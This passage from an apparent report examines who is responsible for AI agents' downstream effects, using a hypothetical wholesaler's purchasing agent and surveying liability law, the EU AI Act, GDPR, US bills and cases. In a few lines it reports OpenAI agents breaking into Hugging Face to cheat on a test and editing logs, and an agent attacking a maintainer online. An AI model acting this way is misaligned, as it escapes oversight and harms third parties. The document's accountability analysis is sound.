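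There is also an economic argument for making an organisation pay for its agent's mistakes. Suppose the purchasing agent saves the wholesaler £20,000 a year, and its mistakes cost suppliers and partners £25,000. If the wholesaler does not pay for the mistakes, it will keep the agent, even though the agent leaves everyone together £5,000 a year worse off. If it does pay, it will improve the agent or stop using it.

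The test makes the wholesaler answer for the wrong bank detail and, if it cancels the standing order, for the supplier's wasted materials. The catalogue is less clear, since the partner was also taking a risk for profit. The test covers far too much if every activity that carries some risk counts. A wholesaler that doubled its orders by telephone would also push up the price of boxes, and nobody would expect it to compensate other buyers. Editing supplier records, unlike keeping a tiger, is neither unusual nor dangerous, although running a hacking exercise with a model's safeguards off might be both. The test covers too little where whoever creates the risk gains nothing from it, such as a volunteer running an agent for an open-source project.

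### The owner test and the law of dogs

Someone harmed by an agent may know nothing about its permissions or training. Under the owner test, they can approach a person without first working out what went wrong inside the agent. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, had no such person to approach.

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center developed this test by analogy with medieval English law on dogs and wild animals. Weinstock explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that they rate agents on dangerousness and on "domesticity", meaning the agent's relationship to a responsible party or how far anyone can control it.

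| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice | Fox: the agent that attacked Shambaugh in a blog post |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a system that helps to prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that empties crypto wallets and answers to nobody |

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* compares AI agents to Pomeranians, pit bulls and wolves. According to the article, whoever is behind a Pomeranian remains responsible for fixing its mistakes and compensating anyone it harms. Pit bulls need closer regulation, and the rules recommended for wolves would keep them away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests digital collars, which are standard data that identify an agent's owner, permissions and authority. A bank's website could turn away any agent without one.

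The purchasing agent has a clear owner, and Weinstock thinks access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so in his comparison of agents to dogs it is probably a pit bull. He likens agents to strays when people set them running and then forget them. The purchasing agent would become a stray if the purchasing manager left and nobody else knew it was still renewing the wholesaler's orders each month.

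Domesticity combines ownership and control, but an organisation can lose control of agents it still owns. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face throughout, even though it had lost control of them and Harvard Magazine presents the intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew whose agents they were. A collar identifying their owner would have helped only if the agents could not remove it, and they had edited some of the logs they could reach.

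"Owner" is also ambiguous. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a law article that sorts deployments by whether one firm builds and runs the agent, the developer and deployer are separate but known, or nobody can identify either. The wholesaler's agent belongs in the middle group, so a supplier might reasonably approach two companies. The test also sets no limit on what the owner answers for, so taken literally it would make the wholesaler answer for the café contract as fully as for the bank detail.

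Weinstock suggests handling agents that nobody can trace to a person through insurance pools, government compensation funds or something like incorporation, which could make the agent itself liable. The article in Marginal Revolution gives a reason to doubt incorporation. Non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and rivers, have worked for two thousand years through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace, but an ownerless agent has no such officeholder.

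### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Wrong bank detail | Unwanted standing order | Partner's bad contract | Regional price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Yes for the edit, doubtful for the error | Yes, if general permission to order is enough | Yes for publishing, no for the contract | Only for its own orders |
| Control | Yes for the record, no for the money | Yes | Yes for the file, no for the contract | Barely |
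| Foreseeability | Yes | Yes | Partly, and less if the partner ignored a warning | Not at first, more once the pattern is known |
| Risk and benefit | Yes, even with good care | Yes | Shared with the partner | A share of unknown size |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no clear limit | It owns one agent of 50 |

Under all five tests, the wholesaler answers for at least part of the bank detail, and it would be unreasonable for the wholesaler to deny that. The standing order is nearly as simple. Disagreement begins when the effect depends on someone else's decision, and it is greatest for the price rise, where even knowing what caused the effect doesn't help.

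Suppose the fast suppliers can serve 40 wholesalers at the normal price, and the price jumps by 10% when a 41st orders. If 50 wholesalers order, removing any one leaves 49, and the price is still 10% higher. Each firm can truthfully say that its agent made no difference to the price, although together the agents caused the whole rise. If the price rose smoothly with demand, each firm would account for a small part of the rise, and its fair share could at least be calculated.

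*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a related difficulty, the problem of "many hands", in which a company causes a bad outcome but so many people took part that no individual is clearly responsible. Mark Bovens set out a remedy for cases within one company in the 2007 article that gave the definition of accountability used earlier. An outsider can hold the company to account as a single actor and leave it to deal with its own staff. Fifty separate wholesalers do not belong to one organisation that could be held to account in this way. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that when large numbers of agents interact, responsibility may become too diffuse to matter, and looking for one responsible owner may then be futile.

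Payment would be a strange remedy for the price rise, because the wholesalers paid the higher prices too and the suppliers received the extra money. Modest steps are reasonable for a company that caused at most a fiftieth of the problem. The wholesaler could vary its agent's delivery rule, tell its trade association what it has noticed and answer a regulator's questions.

### Duties to act, and blame or payment

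Philosophers distinguish forward-looking responsibility, a duty to ensure that something happens or does not happen, from backward-looking responsibility for what has already happened. Duties to warn, correct and repair are forward-looking, while blame and payment are backward-looking. The tests give conflicting answers partly because people use the word "responsibility" for both. Control mostly helps decide who should act, while foreseeability and benefit mostly help decide who should pay.

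*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) places a further duty between the two, the duty to answer for a harm. In its example, a research leader's agent handles her correspondence and, over a week, declines so many low-priority meetings that a student loses her supervision. The student can demand an answer even if the leader did nothing wrong. The leader may justify the agent's choices, excuse them (she could not have known), show that the harm fell outside her role, deny that the agent caused it, or apologise. She is open to blame only if no justification or excuse holds up. The paper treats who should compensate the student as a separate question and leaves it open.

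People can also be compensated without anyone establishing whose mistake caused the harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes no-fault schemes that do this quickly. Hilbert cites the American vaccine fund, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

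There is a good argument that a duty to act can outlast blame and the duty to pay compensation. Suppose an auditor finds, six years on, that an old spreadsheet still holds the wrong account number for the packaging supplier. By then it may be too late for anyone to claim compensation, and the people who wrote rule 12 may have left. The wholesaler can still correct the spreadsheet in a minute, and somebody could lose money if it does not. Its duty depends on what it knows and can do now, so the age of the mistake hardly matters. The duty does not depend on fault either. The partner's café contract may be entirely the partner's misjudgement, but once the wholesaler knows the catalogue is wrong, it should say so before another firm signs a similar contract.

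The argument does not hold for every effect. If the catalogue disclosed a supplier's confidential prices, the wholesaler cannot make competitors forget them, but it can still pay for the lost business. The meaning of "repair" can also be stretched. Sending the supplier its £6,200 settles a debt that the wholesaler already owed, but if repair also covered the supplier's overdraft fees, its lost customers and the stress on its owner, an unlimited duty to repair would amount to unlimited liability. The argument works for warnings and corrections that cost little compared with the harm they prevent.

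A duty to act on what you know is also narrower than a duty to keep looking for errors. The wholesaler has to correct the old spreadsheet when the auditor finds it, but that does not mean it should have spent six years searching for old spreadsheets.

### Other people's choices

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), argued that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and the harm. The partner chose its contract freely and deliberately but did not know that the price of cups was wrong, so its choice was not informed and the wholesaler remains connected to the loss on each case. The wholesaler is not connected to losses from the cafés paying late, because the partner could judge that risk for itself. If the partner spotted the error and signed anyway, hoping to force the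 wholesaler to honour £4.99, its choice was informed and would normally break the connection.

Two sources take firmer positions. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) holds that a company unwilling to "stand by the statements its agents make" does not deserve anyone's business. The catalogue price is such a statement, whoever typed it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends a "downstream principle", under which any party that can make its own decisions is responsible for them, including the decision to act on what someone upstream has supplied. On that view, the partner should have checked the price. But the same work also holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for the agent, so the wholesaler must still answer for publishing the wrong price.

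The principle becomes harder to apply if the partner's own agent downloads the catalogue and signs the café contract with no person involved, because nobody made a free and informed decision about the price of cups. But the partner did decide to let an agent rely on outside prices without checks, which is a reason for the partner to bear some of the loss.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on chains of events involving a user, an AI system and its developer. Participants judged the developer highly causal despite its distance from the outcome. Including the developer also lowered the causal role they gave the user, but not the one they gave the AI. This does not settle who ought to answer for the outcome, but a deployer should not expect the public to overlook its part because other companies stood in between.

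### Handovers and the passage of time

An organisation can transfer some duties to another. Suppose the wholesaler sells its packaging business, and the buyer takes over the standing order. The duty to maintain or cancel the order can pass to the buyer if the buyer accepts it, knows the order exists and receives the credentials to change it. If the wholesaler's old agent still holds the only working credential, the contract has transferred the duty only on paper, because the buyer can't change the order.

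*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) recommends that every party document a "responsibility envelope" before deployment, stating its obligations to parties further down the chain and the limits of its power to intervene. For the sale, this document would list the standing order, the partners that downloaded the catalogue and the records that still need checking. Even after the handover, only the wholesaler can explain why rule 12 allowed the change to record 4471, and any blame for that rule stays with the people who wrote it.

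Later changes by others can also reduce an organisation's responsibility. Hilbert argues that if someone removes a model's safeguards, some of the developer's responsibility should shift to that person. If a partner rewrites half the catalogue's prices before republishing it, the partner answers for those prices and the wholesaler still answers for the rest.

Responsibility weakens over time mostly because other things usually happen as time passes. Records disappear, people make further choices, and those who relied on a mistake get chances to notice it. A partner that renews the café contract after a year of losses can no longer blame the catalogue. The standing order is different because every monthly delivery is a new act under the wholesaler's authority, so the wholesaler is as responsible for deliveries in the third year as for those in the first month.

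An organisation's responsibility for a harm can grow after the agent has acted, if the organisation learns of the harm. Hilbert compares deployers to parents, who have to step in once they know that their child is bullying others online. If the wholesaler hears about the wrong price in March and says nothing until June, there is a stronger case that it should answer for the contracts partners signed in between, because it knew about the error.

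### Can an organisation escape by giving up control?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, he argued that manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but have too little control over a learning machine's behaviour to justify holding them responsible for it. Society must therefore either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* extends this concern to agents, because no user, developer or deployer fully controls what an agent does.

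If a deployer were responsible only for the actions it controlled, it could reduce its responsibility by supervising less. Baum and colleagues argue that the purpose of delegating to an agent is to give up control of individual actions, so any theory that makes such control a condition of responsibility creates a responsibility gap by definition. They instead consider how the deployer set the agent's limits beforehand and reviewed the results afterwards.

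The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, and nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable harm. Baum and colleagues reply, using a distinction from Kiener's earlier work, that someone who has no opportunity at the moment of the harm may have had an earlier one to take precautions against harms of that type. The research leader could not have stopped one misdirected email, but she could have told the agent never to forward unpublished manuscripts. That opportunity is enough for her to owe an explanation, though not necessarily to be blameworthy.

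Their account deals with one person supervising agents. They say it needs further work before it can cover institutions or several agents negotiating with each other. The wholesaler is an institution, and the price rise involves 50 firms' agents, so the account doesn't directly cover either case. The point about precautions still seems to apply to a company, which also chooses its agents' limits before they run. It applies less well to the price rise, because no single firm's precautions could have prevented it.

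Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that responsibility is a pie, where each new party's share reduces the others'. If the agent's vendor supplied faulty software and the wholesaler failed to check the agent's work, both owe a full explanation. This is right for explanations, but the total compensation is fixed. The supplier should receive its £6,200 once, and the two companies have to settle who bears the cost.

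Courts can treat an AI agent's conduct as its deployer's without treating the agent as a person. They already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay that separates an AI system's legal status from the question of who its acts are attributed to. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused a harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains. Researchers cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Хто винен у помилках ШІ* warn that holding a machine responsible when it cannot control its own behaviour may let developers and organisations escape responsibility.

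Anyone who sends an email or publishes a price list gives up control of it, and business would stop if that alone made them answer for everything that followed. An organisation has a poor excuse, though, when it could have kept a check with modest effort and chose not to. A second approval for all 10,000 of the agent's edits, at one minute each, would have taken about 167 hours, which is a fair reason to skip it. But perhaps only 60 of those edits changed a bank account number, and checking them against the suppliers' letters would have taken an hour.

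## What does the law require once a workflow has ended?

None of the statutes, bills and court decisions covered below ends a deployer's liability when its agent's workflow ends. A claim for compensation usually begins with a loss, which often comes after the workflow is over. The purchasing agent finished its work on Tuesday, but the packaging supplier went unpaid on Friday. The law limits liability in other ways, such as by the kind of harm, the relationship between the parties, what other people did between the agent's action and the harm, and time limits that run from an event other than the workflow's end.

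In English law, the Limitation Act 1980 normally gives someone six years from the date of the damage to sue for negligence. If the damage was hard to discover, they may instead have three years from when they could reasonably have known about it, but no more than 15 years from the careless act. The 15-year limit may not start with the workflow, because the careless act could be the drafting of supplier rule 12, months before the agent ran, or a failure to correct the records after someone noticed the mistake.

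### Which losses negligence law covers

Keith (2026) writes in *Panel*, a news report on a Congressional Internet Caucus event, that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury. Each requirement can exclude some of an agent's later effects from such a claim.

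The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. English judges often reach a similar result. In a 1996 case about property valuations, Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have avoided and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The doctor is not liable, even though the injury would not have happened without the bad advice. Similarly, overdraft fees are an obvious risk of entering a supplier's account number carelessly. If the supplier's owner crashes her car on the way to arrange a loan, the wholesaler's mistake contributed to the crash, but the risk of a crash is not what made the mistake careless.

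Under the Restatement, another person's intervening act does not automatically end liability, because the risk of that act may be what made the original conduct careless. Suppose the purchasing agent publishes a file that contains a partner's password, and a thief uses it. The theft is a stranger's deliberate crime, but the wholesaler could still be liable because theft is the main reason not to publish passwords. If a forger copied the catalogue's layout to make false invoices, the wholesaler would have a much better defence, because publishing a layout is not careless. The Restatement is therefore stricter than Hart and Honoré's principle about free, deliberate and informed acts.

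Negligence law also restricts claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss not caused by injury or property damage. In Ultramares Corporation v. Touche (1931), a lender had relied on a rubber importer's accounts, which a firm of auditors had certified. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". English courts have allowed some of these claims since Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), mainly where the speaker took on responsibility towards the person who relied on the statement.

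Most of the harm the purchasing agent could cause is purely financial, so this restriction may protect the wholesaler more than any argument about time. A supplier that received an email addressed to it has a much stronger position than a stranger who found the catalogue online. The restriction does not remove contractual liability. The wholesaler still owes the packaging supplier its £6,200, because paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt.

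An organisation may also have to correct a statement that stops being true while someone is still deciding whether to act on it. In 1934 an English doctor who was selling his practice told the buyers that it earned about £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed the contract four months later, most of the patients had gone. In With v O'Flanagan (1936), the Court of Appeal let the buyers cancel, because he should have corrected what he had told them. If the purchasing agent emails a supplier a sales forecast to persuade it to sign a contract, and the wholesaler learns before the signing that the forecast no longer holds, the wholesaler should correct it, even if the agent finished its part weeks earlier.

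### Employees, agents and tools

An employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employees act within that scope when they perform assigned work or do something subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

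To decide whether an employer is liable for an employee's wrong, English courts ask how closely the wrong is connected to the employee's job. In 2014 an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The data stayed in circulation after he had finished his task of passing it to the company's external auditors. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal grudge against the company.

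If courts applied the same test to AI agents, the unwanted standing order would probably fall within the scope, since the agent was carrying out the wholesaler's business, even though it did so badly. An employer could seldom use the usual defence that the worker acted for personal reasons, because an agent has no private life or grudge to pursue. OpenAI's agents would be a harder case, because breaking into Hugging Face to cheat on a test served no purpose of OpenAI's, but the agents did it while working on a task that OpenAI had set.

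Courts may never need to answer that question. The American law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The firm argues that this works against companies, since a tool cannot act on its own account.

However, the tool theory can also make a victim's case harder. A person harmed by a careless employee does not have to prove that the employer was careless too, but a person harmed by a tool normally has to find a careless human decision behind it, unless a contract or a stricter rule applies. For the wrong bank detail, the supplier's lawyers would probably point to rule 12 as that decision. If the wholesaler had checked every change to a bank account and still missed the error, they would struggle to find one.

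The law is simpler for contracts. According to Dickinson Wright, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form binding contracts even if no person reviewed the deal. An American wholesaler would therefore probably have to honour its agent's standing order or pay to cancel it.

In Mobley v. Workday, a US federal court let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software was an agent of the employers that used it. "Agent" here refers to the company, not its software. The ruling could make a vendor answerable to applicants its customers reject, but it does not make the software anyone's employee.

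### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless, and Article 4 defines software as a product. The directive entered into force in December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

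The deadline matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late, someone injured there has to rely on existing national law in the meantime. The German cabinet approved its bill in December 2025, but a company operating across Europe has to check each country separately.

The new directive can hold a manufacturer liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the manufacturer still controls the product's software or updates. Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11 keeps this defence but removes it for defects caused by software, updates, or a lack of updates needed for safety, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. Article 4 defines control to include the ability to supply updates,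 directly or through someone else. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider when it left the manufacturer's control, if that was after the sale, and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning.

If a company sells an agent that organises files on home computers, and a later update leads the agent to delete a family's photographs, the company cannot rely on the original version having been safe. Even if the agent's task ended in seconds, that does not affect the company's liability.

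Under Article 17, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, unless the injured person has started proceedings by then. The limit is 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. If someone substantially modifies the product, a new period begins for the modified version. Within these periods, Article 16 gives a person three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable.

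The ten years run from when the product goes on the market, so victims of the same mistake can have very different amounts of time. If the file-organising agent goes on sale in March 2027 and nobody substantially modifies it, a family that loses its photographs in April 2027 has almost the full period, while a family that loses them in January 2037 has about two months.

The directive will not help most people harmed by the purchasing agent. Only natural persons can claim, so a packaging company cannot. Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, except for property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A lost sale or a misdirected payment does not count on its own. The wholesaler is also a user of the agent, not its manufacturer, though it could acquire a manufacturer's duties under Article 8 if it substantially modified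 the software outside the original maker's control and then supplied it to others or put it into service.

### Monitoring and logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is mainly a set of safety rules that public authorities enforce, with fines for breaches. It does not give injured people a general right to compensation. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help them prove their claims.

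The most demanding rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in products that already need safety checks and AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The system for emergency patients, which Weinstock classed as a pit bull, would qualify, but an agent that updates supplier records normally would not.

For high-risk systems, the Act divides continuing duties between the deployer and the provider, usually the company that developed the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless another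 law sets a different period. Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for logs the provider controls. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

These duties apply to the system as a whole rather than to each workflow. A hospital could therefore comply with the monitoring rule by tracking its triage system's overall error rate, without ever following up the decisions it made on a particular night.

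Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can come after the system's run has ended. Suppose the triage system wrongly places a patient low on the list, a nurse follows the list, and the patient dies three hours later. The incident qualifies if the ranking indirectly led to the death, even though the run was over in a second and a person made the final choice.

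Article 73 then requires the provider to report the incident to the authorities once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "indirectly" therefore widens the duty to report, but a court deciding who pays compensation would still apply national rules about causation.

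The six-month minimum for logs can be too short. If a recruitment system rejects an applicant in January and she learns in September that it may have treated her unfairly, a company that kept its logs for only six months may have no record of the decision.

An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A deployer with a high-risk system does not yet have to meet the log and monitoring duties above, though it would be unwise to delete records that it may need in court.

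### Telling others about corrected data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, comes closest to requiring an organisation to follow an effect downstream. Under Article 19, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data at a person's request must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks who the recipients are, the organisation must tell them. The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR keeps an equivalent rule.

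Personal data means information about a living person, which includes a self-employed driver's account number but not a large packaging company's. If the agent enters the wrong number for the driver and he asks the wholesaler to correct it, the wholesaler has to correct its own record and tell recipients of the old number, such as its outside accountancy firm. To do this, it needs a record of where the data went. It also needs that record when people ask for access to their data, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that they are normally entitled to the names of recipients, not just a list of categories.

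Article 19 refers to corrections and erasures made under other parts of the GDPR, such as Article 16, which gives the person concerned a right to correction. If the wholesaler finds the mistake before anyone complains, it must still take reasonable steps to correct it, because Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate. That duty also covers spreadsheets inside the company, even though the people who hold them may not count as recipients.

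If an organisation has made personal data public and then has to erase it, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants copies and links removed. The organisation can take account of cost and the available technology. The wholesaler would not have to find everyone who downloaded a catalogue containing the driver's home address, but it could easily write to the partners on its list.

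Correcting one record is not always enough. A man asked the Belgian telephone company Proximus to leave his number out of its directories. It did so, but an automatic update from his own telephone provider put the number back. Proximus had also passed his details to other directories. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that a company in this position must take appropriate steps to inform the other organisations that supplied or received the data. For the wholesaler, this means checking that the next overnight import does not restore the error, and fixing the source if it does.

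Neither Article 17 nor Article 19 sets a date after which the organisation can ignore recipients. Their limits are impossibility, disproportionate effort and reasonableness, which depend on the number of recipients and how much harm the data could do.

Under the GDPR, an organisation must normally report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If an agent exposes data in January and nobody notices until March, the 72 hours begin in March.

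### American law and proposals

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI agents. California's AB 316, mentioned earlier, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, and it doesn't create a new right to sue. For a downstream effect, the defences that usually matter are ones it leaves open, such as unforeseeability or someone else's fault. The wholesaler could no longer blame the agent for the wrong price of paper cups, but it could still say that the partner should have checked the price.

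The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its chair at the time, Lina Khan, said in September 2024, when announcing five cases about AI, that existing law contains no exemption for AI. In December 2025 the FTC set aside the order in one of those cases, against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate false product reviews, after concluding that the original complaint did not meet the legal standard. The FTC therefore seems less willing to pursue a company for what its customers might do with a tool than for its own false claims or poor safeguards. At the event that Keith reported, the former FTC official Aaron Rieke similarly argued that the legal focus would be on the company's conduct, not the model's.

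Current proposals focus mainly on hacking law because of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already makes unauthorised access to computers a crime, and Dickinson Wright notes that victims with losses of at least $5,000 can sue. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points to the statute's provision on reckless damage, and suggests that a company could face liability if it deliberately turned off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to the outside world. But that provision applies only if the access itself was intentional, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company meant its agents to enter the victim's system, or persuade a court to treat the agent's purpose as the company's.

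The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, aims to close this gap. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would expose operators and developers to criminal and civil liability. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either one.

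This would shift attention to what the company knew about its agent and away from whether anyone meant to break in. Anthropic and OpenAI both knew that the models in their tests could hack, because the tests measured hacking ability. Whether a misunderstanding about an internet connection amounts to recklessness or a lack of reasonable safeguards would still be debatable. The bill would not cover the wholesaler's wrong account number, since entering it was not hacking.

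The bill is not law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, lists it among proposals facing the next Congress, along with Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would also let people sue over hacking by agents. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so both would need to be reintroduced in January 2027. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes, has a similar name but deals with agents' access to online platforms.

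Two lawsuits against OpenAI may produce rulings sooner. Dickinson Wright reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, is suing the company under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting that case. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

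| Rule | Status in mid-November 2026 | What starts the duty or the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December 2026, for products marketed after that date | The product reaching the market, and the victim learning of the damage |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Use of the system, or a serious incident |
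| GDPR duty to tell recipients | In force | A correction or erasure |
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A lawsuit that alleges harm from AI |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | In force | Unauthorised access |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposal | Hacking damage or loss, or a developer's lack of safeguards |

### What courts have decided

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot's statement that affected a customer after their conversation had ended. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought the tickets and travelled, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow applications after the journey.

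Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It saw no reason why he should have known to trust one page of the website over another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

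Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result, but the Moffatt decision is weak authority. It comes from a small claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer dealing directly with the airline. The tribunal did not have to decide what would happen if he had posted the chatbot's answer online and a stranger had relied on it, or if the chatbot had booked something by mistake.

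A Munich court went further in May 2026, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that a summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. German courts have generally treated a search engine as an indirect contributor to unlawful content, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as directly responsible, reasoning that the summary made new claims found in none of its sources, rather than only listing those sources, and that Google had introduced and controlled the system that produced it.

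According to the judgment's published headnotes (LG München I, 2026), Google could not rely on the EU rules that protect search engines and companies hosting other people's content. The court also rejected the argument that readers should have checked the sources. A summary that looks like a complete answer gives them little reason to do so.

The decision is not final, and Google plans to appeal against the temporary injunction, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Another German court, in Hamm, reached a similar view under unfair competition law in May 2026, and that case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich judgment with a decision that took a different approach, and treats both as initial guidance on when an AI system's output counts as the provider's own statement.

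Vetrugno concludes that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. That seems too broad a conclusion to draw from a ruling at an early stage of one case. An order to stop publishing a false summary also does little about its later effects. The Munich court did not have to decide whether Google must compensate the publisher for customers who had already gone elsewhere, or whether it must contact websites that had copied the claim. Neither this case nor Moffatt concerned an agent that changes records, sends payments or places orders.

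### Terms of service that move responsibility to the customer

Companies that supply agents use contracts to place much of the risk on their customers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, using the versions online in February 2026. Two researchers read them independently and sorted their clauses by subject, including who owns the output, who is responsible for it and how much the provider will pay.

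The providers commonly gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for checking it, but the amount of risk they transferred to users varied. Cursor, Replit and JetBrains required users to indemnify them, meaning to cover their losses, for at least some claims. Anthropic's consumer terms limited its total liability to the amount the customer had paid or $100, whichever was greater. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims about output, but not if they had disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

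These terms mostly assume that a person reviews what the tool produces. Treude argues that the terms treat an agent's work as an extension of what the user intended, however much the agent decided for itself. Anthropic's documents do mention "actions", including the manipulation of software, but none of the documents addresses how responsibility should be divided across a long session of prompts, tool calls and changes. The study covers a small group of tools at one date, and Treude calls the findings preliminary. The study offers no legal interpretation, so it cannot show which clauses a court would enforce.

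Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A customer that accepts such terms may have to compensate people its agent harms without being able to recover the money from the provider.

### Why the contract does not bind a stranger

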